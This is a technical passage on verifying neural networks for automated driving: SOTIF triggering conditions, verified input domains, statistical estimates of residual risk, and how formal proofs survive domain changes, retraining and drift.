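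If a map check had kept Autopilot from switching on, the car's driver would have had to steer and would probably have been watching the road, though the check would not have made the lorry driver yield. An OOD detector would have been a poor substitute for the map, because a straight highway looks much the same to a camera whether or not farm entrances open onto it.

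## How do the triggering conditions and unknown scenarios of the SOTIF standard relate to a verified domain?

ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise even when every part works as built. The NTSB, for example, did not attribute the Delray Beach crash to a broken component. ISO (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards from "functional insufficiencies". A separate series, ISO 26262, covers hardware and software faults.

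A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance of the system. For example, a specification may omit an uncommon road sign or set an incomplete rule for the distance to the car in front. Performance insufficiencies include a sensor with too short a range and an actuator with limited capability. A formal proof establishes that a network meets a specification, so it cannot reveal that the specification is insufficient.

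### Triggering conditions and the four areas

An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The definition also includes conditions that keep the system from preventing or detecting foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep.

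In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, perhaps a sign on the outside of a bend. ISO calls a condition a "potential" triggering condition until someone establishes that it can cause such a reaction. A driver switching on a system outside its ODD also counts as one, whether or not the car could have prevented it.

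The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows them and whether they are hazardous, as Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) explain in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*. The area numbers for hazardous scenarios come from the clause headings of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the standard. The examples in the table are for a hypothetical lane-keeping system.

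| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Area 2: tests have shown that the system loses the lane markings in dense fog | Area 3: the polished tank of a lorry reflects the markings, and the car steers towards the reflection |
| Not hazardous | Area 1: a dry road in daylight, which the developer has analysed and tested | Area 4: a circus trailer of a shape that nobody considered, which the system handles correctly |

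To shrink the two hazardous areas, developers first analyse the design for insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them. One common method, STPA, starts from unsafe control actions and works back to their causes. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes its use on a lane-keeping system under various triggering conditions. If the system's response to a condition is unacceptable, developers can change the system, restrict its use or have it hand control to the driver, and then retest the known hazardous scenarios. To find unknown ones, they use methods such as randomised simulation and long-term driving, and they keep watching for incidents after release.

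Discovering a hazardous scenario moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, but the car is no safer until the developer addresses it. ISO also does not expect the hazardous areas to become empty. The developer sets an acceptance criterion, such as at most one accident in a given number of kilometres, and a validation target to show that the system meets the criterion, such as a certain number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour.

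### Where a proof fits

The four areas contain scenarios, which unfold over time and involve the whole vehicle, while a verified region V contains inputs to one network. Let X(s) be the set of all inputs that the network could receive during scenario s. A proof of property P on V lets a developer count s as known and not hazardous, with respect to one particular hazard, if

1. the network does not contribute to the hazard as long as its outputs satisfy P;
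2. X(s) is contained in V; and
3. the sensors, the other software, the actuators and the driver behave as the safety argument assumes.

Such a proof can also cover scenarios that nobody has considered individually. The HorizontalCAS proof, for example, applies to every encounter within its assumptions, including combinations of distance and heading that no engineer listed. But these scenarios can only be new combinations of attributes that the developer has already modelled.

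A counterexample does not automatically put a scenario in Area 2. In ISO's terms, it may reveal an "output insufficiency" of one element, which contributes to hazardous behaviour alone or together with the insufficiencies of other elements. For one of the ACAS Xu properties, the network's advisories in the 35 counterexamples turned out to be acceptable. If an image-formation model supplied the network's input, the counterexample includes physical values, such as a sun height of 7 degrees. These values make it a potential triggering condition that engineers can try to reproduce on a test track.

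### A stable network that is wrong

Suppose the network in ISO's braking example has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and gives an image of a road sign a score of 5 for "vehicle" and 3 for "sign". By the rule for classifiers given earlier, its answer cannot change within a distance of 2/√2, or about 1.41, from that image. For an image of a real car with scores of 4 for "vehicle" and 3.5 for "sign", the guaranteed distance is about 0.35, a quarter of the distance for the wrong answer. If the car brakes for the sign, the proof guarantees that it will also brake for every altered image of the sign within 1.41 of the original.

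Researchers often avoid this problem by counting only test images that a network classifies correctly and robustly. This works for the test images, because a person has checked each label, but it gives no assurance about other signs. To capture the hazard, the property has to refer to what is really on the road. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives requirements of this kind for a stop-sign detector. When there is a stop sign on the car's path within 80 metres, the network has to detect it in 95 per cent of frames. When there is none, the probability that the network reports one has to be below 1 per cent per frame.

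Even these requirements capture the hazard only indirectly. At 20 frames per second, an error rate just under 1 per cent allows a false stop sign about every five seconds. The car is safe only if the software that makes driving decisions waits for several detections before braking and the false detections do not all come in a row.

### Low sun on a wet road

A scenario can lie inside the ODD while its images lie outside the verified region. Suppose the ODD of a lane-keeping system allows wet roads and sun heights of 5 to 60 degrees. The developer verifies the network with an image-formation model that has inputs for sun height and rain intensity but always draws a dull road surface. After a shower, with the sun at 6 degrees, the wet road reflects sunlight towards the camera and a bright band hides the lane markings. The rain has stopped and the sun height is in range, so all the inputs to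 the image-formation model have permitted values. But that model could not have produced this image, so the proof does not cover it.

A developer can easily leave out such an attribute. Hawkins lists six features that the stop-sign detector should be robust to: rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, how much of the sign is obscured, and how damaged it is. Each has three or four levels, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the developer needs data for every viable one. None of the six features separates a wet road from a dry one once the rain has stopped. Hawkins calls the list simplified, but a data set's labels can have the same gap. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, used a public set of driving recordings whose rain label does not separate falling rain from a wet road, and whose "clear" scenes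 may include roads still wet from earlier rain. A developer who counted labels in those recordings would not notice if wet roads in sunshine were missing.

The reflection resembles what EASA calls a novelty, because every parameter that anyone checks is in range. But a novelty reveals a parameter missing from the ODD, and this ODD deliberately includes wet roads. The gap is instead in the image-formation model. The developer therefore has to either add water on the road to the model and repeat the verification, or exclude low sun on wet roads from the ODD.

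ISO also defines a triggering condition by its effect, whereas EASA defines a novelty by its relation to the ODD. Snow on the runway markings is therefore a novelty even if the landing aid still works correctly, but the reflection is a triggering condition only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour.

### A correct network with late brakes

Suppose a verifier has proved that a braking network commands full braking whenever there is a stationary obstacle within 30 metres. The car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and decelerates at 7.93 metres per second squared, as in the braking benchmark described earlier. If the brakes respond at once, the car needs

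20² / (2 × 7.93) = 25.2 metres

and stops 4.8 metres before the obstacle. If they respond 0.3 seconds late, the car travels another 6 metres first. It would then need 31.2 metres, so it hits the obstacle at about 16 km/h. The network has done exactly what the property requires in both cases.

A closed-loop proof can include the brake delay as a range. If the delay can be up to half a second, the network has to command braking at 35.2 metres, and the developer has to verify that stronger property. Someone also has to show that the delay is never longer, even when the brakes are cold or worn. ISO 21448 accordingly has separate subclauses on verifying the sensors, the planning algorithm, the actuators and the integrated system.

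### AI errors and the input space in ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers output insufficiencies (in the SOTIF standard's sense), systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. According to the introduction in the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), developers deal with malfunctions by adapting or extending ISO 26262, and with functional insufficiencies by extending ISO 21448. The specification adds a causal model of the sources of an AI system's insufficiencies, which developers use to derive safety requirements and risk-reduction measures. Developers still analyze hazards at the vehicle level, under the older standards.

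ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define the AI system's input space and refine it until it is detailed enough to start development. Hawkins divides this space into two parts. The semantic input space describes the operating environment as an ODD based on ISO 34503. The syntactic input space describes properties of the data that reach the network, such as image size and resolution. The first part corresponds roughly to the set of conditions O and the second to the format of the network's inputs, but neither supplies the function from conditions to images that a proof needs.

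The specification also has a rule for requirements that the AI system meets in only part of its input space. Developers have to identify these cases and report them, with the subdomains where the known insufficiencies occur, to the team responsible for the encompassing system. This suits formal verification well, because developers can report the cells of an ODD in which a verifier could not prove a property, and the vehicle team can then add another sensor for those conditions. The rule can't help with the wet road, because developers can report only the limitations that someone has found.

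Hawkins's example includes evidence of this kind for fog. DeepCert, a method that combines tests with formal verification, showed that the chosen detector reached the required average precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. This level has no physical unit, so someone would have to convert it to visibility in metres before the vehicle team could use it as a limit.

The example also shows how a data set can meet a requirement and still leave a gap. The system is meant for British roads, but its roughly 52,000 images come from Germany. The developers removed the signs that do not exist in Britain, so every remaining sign is a valid British one. The data set still lacks British signs that are not used on German roads, and such a sign could be a triggering condition. In February 2026, ISO marked the specification for revision, and it is also reviewing the SOTIF standard.

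### Searching for triggering conditions

Experts can name the obvious conditions, and data can point to the ones they missed. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, developed a method for this at Bosch. They applied it to a network that detects vehicles with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses:

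1. Experts list conditions that could make the network miss an object, such as occlusion by another vehicle.
2. A statistical model learns from recorded data how often misses occur under each combination of conditions.
3. In new data, the method flags every scene with too many outcomes that the model considers rare. At a 5 per cent level, it flags a scene with 40 objects if more than two of the outcomes are among the rarest 5 per cent.
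4. Experts look at the flagged scenes and suggest a missing condition, such as dense traffic.
5. They add the condition to the model, and if fewer scenes are then surprising, the condition is worth keeping.

One flagged scene showed cars loaded on a trailer, which few people would think to list. The method finds only conditions that occur in the recordings and that an expert can recognise, and some surprising scenes contained labelling errors.

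Simulation can produce scenes that no one has recorded. Hodge and colleagues use language models to write scenarios for a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. A second model critiques each scenario, the simulator runs the improved version 50 times, and the results guide the next scenario. In 512 scenarios, this approach led to more failures than placing obstacles at random. Dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point were particularly difficult for the robot, which had 89 collisions in 50 runs of one such scenario.

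Hodge and colleagues treat any scenario that violates a safety limit as a triggering condition, a broader definition than ISO's. The scenario with 89 collisions also had 20 tiles around the edge of the room, so a developer would have to vary the obstacles and the tiles separately to find out which matters. The robot's controller learned by trial and error, and the study did not test a car's perception.

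Patel and Jung tested suspected conditions instead of searching for new ones. Their LiDAR detector rejects detections when its networks disagree too much. They chose a rejection threshold under one condition to keep wrong detections below a set share of the accepted ones, then used it under another. With a limit of 10 per cent, thresholds chosen for nearby cars often failed to meet the limit for distant ones, as did thresholds chosen in clear weather when used in rain. In one comparison, the share of wrong detections rose from 9 per cent in clear weather to 17 per cent in rain.

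The problem in rain did not show up in a common quality score, which measures how well the detector's uncertainty separates right from wrong detections. The score rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. The detector made more mistakes in rain but ranked them as well as before. With a stricter limit of 1 per cent, the thresholds that still worked after a change of condition did so by rejecting at least 71 per cent of the correct detections. A vehicle using such a threshold would rarely brake for an object that wasn't there, but it would ignore most of the cars its detector had correctly found.

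The severity of failures matters as well as their number. *When and How Severely* (2026) reports that no single noise threshold fits all scenarios for driving models that combine vision, language and action. The scenarios with the loosest thresholds did not have the lowest rates of severe failures.

### Estimating the risk from unknown scenarios

No proof or search can list the scenarios that remain unknown, but developers can estimate how often they will cause trouble. The simplest case is a test without any hazardous event. If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate:

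λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 hours without an event, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most one event per 1,000 hours. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour would take 30 million hours without an event, or about 82 years for a fleet of 100 cars each driving ten hours a day. A single event in n hours raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. The bound holds only if the test routes resemble later use, the system stays the same and someone notices every event.

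*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) mentions an estimate that validating a highway function may take more than 6.62 billion kilometres of driving. Driving that far without an event would show a rate of at most one event per 2.2 billion kilometres.

A proof can shorten such a test. Suppose the network's inputs lie in the verified region for 90 per cent of operating hours, and the proof rules out the hazard there under all three conditions listed earlier. The hazard rate in the remaining hours can then be ten times as high, 10⁻⁶ per hour, without the overall rate exceeding 10⁻⁷. Showing this takes 3 million hours of driving outside the verified region, and the developer can skip the other 27 million. This reduction depends on knowing that the share is 90 per cent.

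Using near misses can also reduce the amount of driving needed. Extreme value analysis fits a curve to the most critical moments in recorded traffic, such as the shortest times to collision, and extrapolates to actual collisions. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that Åsljung and colleagues got results consistent with accident statistics from much less driving. But the estimates depended heavily on how they measured criticality.

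The 3/n rule also applies to proportions, with independent test cases in place of hours. Patel and Jung calculate that showing an error rate of at most 1 per cent takes at least 299 cases without an error, or 368 at the stricter confidence level of their final test. Successive frames show almost the same scene, so only whole recordings count as independent cases. One of their data sets had 968 frames of daytime rain from only 24 recordings. Neither data set had enough recordings to show that the detector met the 1 per cent limit under any condition.

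If a test does produce failures, their variety indicates how many kinds are still missing. Suppose 2,000 test drives produce 60 failures, at most one per drive, and engineers sort them into 14 types. Six types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next drive reveals a new type is

types seen exactly once / number of drives = 6 / 2,000 = 0.3 per cent,

or about one drive in 333. Dividing by the number of failures instead gives the chance that the next failure is of a new type, 6/60 or 10 per cent.

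If one drive is set aside, its failure is new relative to the other drives only if its type occurred once. The share of such drives therefore estimates how often a further drive would reveal a new type of failure. This assumes that the drives are independent and come from a fixed mix of conditions. The estimate also depends on how the engineers sort failures into types. If they merge two of the types that occurred once into a single type, "glare", only four types that occurred once remain, and the estimate falls to 0.2 per cent with no change to the car. If no type occurred exactly once, the estimate is zero, even though a further drive could still reveal a new type.

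A developer who wants to stop testing needs an upper bound on the chance of a new type, as well as an estimate. If the developer checks an ordinary 95 per cent bound after every test and stops as soon as it looks good, the chance of error rises above 5 per cent. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this with an imaginary bet. In a simplified version, the developer stakes 1 unit on the claim that the chance of a new type is below 1 per cent. Each test multiplies the stake by 1.01 if it finds no new type and by 0.01 if it finds one. If the claim is false, the stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore check the stake after every test and stop when it reaches 20, which takes 302 tests if no new type appears.

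The full method spreads the stake over bets of different sizes and starting times, so that one discovery does not wipe it out. It also lets developers count a failure as a new type if the existing countermeasures would not have dealt with it, a definition that suits safety work. On records of AI coding agents at work, the method gave tighter bounds than the standard Good–Turing-based bounds.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea beyond conditions that have never occurred to include those that have occurred too rarely to assess reliably. For example, a developer with only two recordings of low sun on a wet road knows little about how the network performs in that condition.

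All these figures apply to the mix of conditions in the tests. Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where the mix differs in later use, which helps if, say, rain was twice as common in the tests as it will be on the road. But if all 2,000 drives took place in summer, no reweighting can estimate how many new types of failure will appear when it first snows.

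## What becomes of a proof when the domain changes after verification?

A proof can lose its relevance after verification because later changes can affect anything the argument it supports depends on, including the network f, the declared domain D, the property P, and the premise that every operational input lies in D.

If an operator extends the ODD of a motorway system to include night driving, D has to grow, because night images lie outside it. The old proof still holds for the old images but doesn't cover the new ones. Some extensions leave D unchanged. For example, a network that receives only distances and speeds may get the same range of inputs when its operator expands into a neighbouring city.

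The operating environment can also change while the wording of the ODD stays the same. For example, a road authority might replace painted lane markings with a new pattern. The new markings still meet the ODD's requirement for "visible lane markings", but the camera now records images that the developer never considered. Replacing the camera can have the same effect. In both cases f, D and P are unchanged and the proof still holds, but the premise about operational inputs may now be false.

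Retraining the network, or rounding its weights to fit a smaller processor, produces a new f, so the old proof is about a function that is no longer in use.

| Change | What changes in the argument | Status of the old proof | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ODD | D shrinks | Holds | Nothing |
| Larger ODD | D usually grows | Holds on the old part of D only | Verify the added part |
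| Drift | Operational inputs may leave D | True, but may not apply to the inputs received | Compare new inputs with D |
| Retraining | f | Void for the new network | Verify again, or transfer the proof |

### Extending the domain

If a developer has divided the domain into cells, the proofs for the existing cells still hold when the domain is extended. The hypothetical landing aid had 88 cells. Extending its ranges to distances of 6 kilometres and sun heights of 0 degrees gives 10 × 12 = 120 cells, of which only 32 need a new proof. But if the developer also has to retrain the image-formation model to render a low sun, all 120 cells need new proofs, because the verified function consists of the image model and the network together.

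Developers can sometimes avoid a full proof even for the added part of the domain. In the two-input example network, the proof on the unit square showed that h1 lies in [0, 1] and h2 is 0. If x1 may now go down to −0.5, interval arithmetic gives the same two ranges. The last step of the old proof starts from these ranges, so it applies unchanged.

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a general method:

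1. During the original proof, store a set for each layer that contains all the values the layer can produce. Each stored set leads into the next, and the last one satisfies the property.
2. For the enlarged domain, check whether the values after the second layer still lie in the stored set for that layer. If they do, the rest of the old proof applies.
3. If they do not, calculate a new set for that layer and check whether the following layer brings the values back inside its stored set. Continue in this way through the network.
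4. If the values never return to a stored set, use another method or verify the enlarged domain from scratch.

The check in the second step has to be more precise than the original calculation, because a larger domain usually gives wider ranges. In one example, two inputs range from −1 to 1, and interval arithmetic bounds a second-layer neuron by 12. When the inputs may go up to 1.1, the bound rises to 12.4, which is outside the stored range. An exact solver finds that the neuron never exceeds 6.2 on the larger domain, so the old proof still covers it. The interval bound is loose because it is calculated as if two first-layer neurons could reach their highest values together, although one peaks when x2 is low and the other when x2 is high.

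The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If both inputs of the example network can go up to 1.05, h2 can reach 0.1, which is outside its stored range, which contains only 0. The property still holds on this larger domain, since the nearest failure is 0.075 beyond the square, but the stored ranges cannot prove it.

Cheng and Yan tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car that used a camera to follow a race track. Its network chose a point in the image for the car to steer towards. They verified only the layers after the convolutional layers, which process the image. They defined the domain D by the range of each value entering the verified part, using ranges from recorded data plus a buffer. As the car kept driving, some images produced values outside these ranges, and they enlarged D to include those values. Checking the enlarged domain took between 0.16 and 5.27 per cent of the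 original verification time in four cases.

The property held every time, so the experiment does not show the consequences of a failed extension. A developer who enlarges D in this way must also check whether P is still the right requirement. A steering limit that is safe by day may be too loose at night, and verification would not detect this.

Other records from a proof remain valid only when the domain shrinks. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store the combinations of active and inactive neurons that a verifier has found to be impossible. For example, h2 is never positive on the unit square. This holds on every part of the square but not on a larger square. Reusing the stored combinations made three kinds of analysis up to 1.9 times faster, including the search for the largest radius at which a network is robust.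 A developer who expects to try several domains can therefore benefit from starting with the largest and narrowing it after each failure.

How often new values fit the stored ranges depends on the network. Das, Ugare and colleagues studied this in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026), using many related checks on one image, each allowing a different group of pixels to change. The saving is roughly the share of checks that fit multiplied by the share of layers they can skip. If 60 per cent of checks fit after the third of seven layers, the verifier saves about 34 per cent of the work (0.6 × 4/7), minus the time spent preparing and comparing ranges.

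When ranges were stored at two fixed layers, 87 per cent of the checks for one digit classifier fitted the stored ranges, and verification ran 1.91 times as fast as without them. For a classifier trained on adversarial examples, only 0.5 per cent fitted, and verification was slower than without stored ranges. Das and colleagues then wrote a program that first tries 200 sample checks and uses the results to choose the layers. This raised the share for the second classifier to 88.7 per cent and made verification 1.17 times as fast as without stored ranges. If no layer seems worthwhile, the program doesn't use stored ranges.

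### Retraining the network

The same stored sets can help verify a new network. Cheng and Yan check, layer by layer, whether the new weights still map each stored set into the next. Each check involves only one layer and is independent of the others, so they can all run at once. If a single layer fails, the developer can calculate a larger set for it and check whether a later layer maps the result back into its stored set. In the worst case, the first layer fails and the developer has to verify the whole network again.

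On the model car, the slowest of these checks took between 4 and 9 per cent of the original time for three retrained networks, and 38 per cent for a fourth whose original proof had been quick. The team kept the convolution weights fixed. If they had retrained those too, the same photograph would have given the verified part different input values, and the recorded ranges would no longer have described the car's inputs.

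A change to the output weights alone is easy to assess. On the unit square, the example network's inner values (h1, h2) form a vector of length at most 1, and the lowest score is 0.5. If the vector of changes to the two output weights is shorter than 0.5, the score changes by less than 0.5 and stays positive. This bound is cautious because h2 is always 0 on the square, so its weight could change from 10 to 1,000 without affecting the score there.

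Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse the tree of cases that a verifier produced by fixing neurons as active or inactive, instead of the ranges it calculated. For a new network with the same architecture and the same property, their tool IVAN proceeds as follows:

1. Remove splits that did little to improve the bounds for the old network.
2. Start from the cases at the ends of the remaining branches, and calculate new bounds for the new network in each.
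3. Split any undecided case further, preferring neurons whose splits worked well before.

In a small example, a verifier needed nine bound calculations from scratch, five when it started from the old tree, and three when it started from that tree with one useless split removed. IVAN does not reuse bounds from the old proof without checking them, so if the networks differ more than expected, it takes longer but does not return a false proof.

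IVAN was on average 2.4 times faster than verifying from scratch for image classifiers with rounded weights, and 3.8 times faster for the ACAS Xu networks. The advantage shrank as the changes to the network grew. When Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by 2 per cent, IVAN was faster on all five classifiers they tried, but at 10 per cent it was slower on four of them. Extensive retraining may therefore leave little of the earlier verification worth reusing.

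A developer often wants to know first whether the new network has lost the property. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, use the old tree to search first the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. On 1,445 problems with rounded or pruned networks (pruning sets some weights to zero), their tool was much faster than IVAN in many cases where the property failed, and about as fast where it held. This makes sense because a better search order can find a counterexample sooner and end the search, but a proof has to cover every case whatever the order.

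A manufacturer may also receive an updated network from a supplier who keeps the weights secret. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that an update stayed within a declared limit, without revealing the weights. For the language model GPT-2, the proof was 1.7 megabytes and took about 10 milliseconds to check. If the weights have changed by at most ε, and the output changes by at most L per unit of change in the weights, the output changes by at most L × ε. The old property still holds if its margin on D is larger than L × ε. This L measures sensitivity to the weights and has to hold for every input in D, and the resulting bound can be much larger than the actual change in output.

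### Noticing drift

These methods can be applied only after somebody notices that the domain has changed. In the draft ISO/IEC standard on statistical methods, assessment during operation aims to check that the domain of use is "still compatible with the one upon which it has been validated". The draft would require an organisation to collect representative data regularly and test the network against its original thresholds, and to do so more often where the risk is higher. If a network continues to learn in service, the organisation would have to assess each update on both the earlier and the current data. A later re-evaluation would repeat the original verification and validation and document how the network and the domain have changed.

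For deployment, the draft recommends checking statistically that new hardware or arithmetic has not caused the network to cross its thresholds. It refers readers to the standard on formal methods for details of how rounding and reordered calculations affect a network.

These tests measure performance, so they can miss drift that moves inputs outside D, where the proof does not apply. If a detector still finds 95 per cent of lane markings after the road authority changes their pattern, it passes, although many of its images may now lie outside D. Anyone relying on the proof also has to compare the collected inputs with D.

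Monitor records can also reveal drift. Suppose a monitor rejects one input in 1,000 during the first year and one in 100 during the third. Even if every rejection was correct, the tenfold increase shows that the declared domain fits the operation less well than before. Monitoring the distribution of inputs, which EASA's *Concept Paper* calls for, helps to detect such trends. If an applicant then adds a new condition such as snow cover to the ODD, the existing proof does not cover it. The developer first has to add a snow-cover input to the image-formation model and then verify the added images.

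Another approach updates the declared domain during operation. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, verify a network while it runs. When the input is video from a camera, the verifier proves robustness around the current image before the system uses the network's output, so nobody has to list all possible images beforehand. If the proof fails, the system stops and its developers repair the network.

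To keep up with new images, the verifier reuses results from earlier ones. It divides the problem into cases and keeps the verdict for a case if its input set is unchanged or has shrunk, or if a stored margin is large enough for the change. Otherwise it calculates new bounds but keeps the old division into cases. This made verification up to 100 times faster. With video, most of the time saved has to come from using stored margins and old divisions, because a ball around a new image never lies inside an equally large ball around the previous one. As with any local robustness proof, an answer shown to be stable may still be wrong.

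### Recording the domain in a safety argument

People are more likely to notice a change if the safety argument states the premise about operational inputs as an assumption of its own, apart from the proof. The developer has to keep this record separately from the verifier's input file. It needs four entries:

- an owner, who decides whether a reported change affects the assumption;
- a version, which ties the domain to one network, one set of sensors and one edition of the ODD;
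- a monitor, with a limit on how many rejections are acceptable;
- a rule that states which events require a new proof.

For the toy network that receives rain intensity and speed, the record could read:

> Assumption 7, version 3 (owner: vehicle safety manager): Every input that network N12 uses in service lies in domain D3, which allows rain readings of 0 to 12 mm/h at speeds of 0 to 130 km/h, and readings up to 52 mm/h at speeds of 0 to 60 km/h. A verifier has proved that the score of N12 is positive throughout D3. The on-board monitor rejects any input outside D3, and a workshop checks every six months that the rain gauge is accurate to within 2 mm/h. Any change to the network, the sensors or the ODD, a failed gauge check, or more than five rejections in 1,000 hours suspends this claim until the owner has reviewed D3, obtained a valid proof and issued a new version.

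The gauge check is needed because the monitor receives only readings. If an ageing gauge reads 5 mm/h too low, the car may drive at 130 km/h in rain of 15 mm/h while every input stays inside D3. The proof about N12 remains valid, but the car is outside its ODD.

The record for a camera-based network also needs to include the image-formation model and how often someone compares the model's images with real ones. That comparison could require suspending the claim immediately, as it would for the braking benchmark's colour world model, whose proofs allowed for no pixel error.
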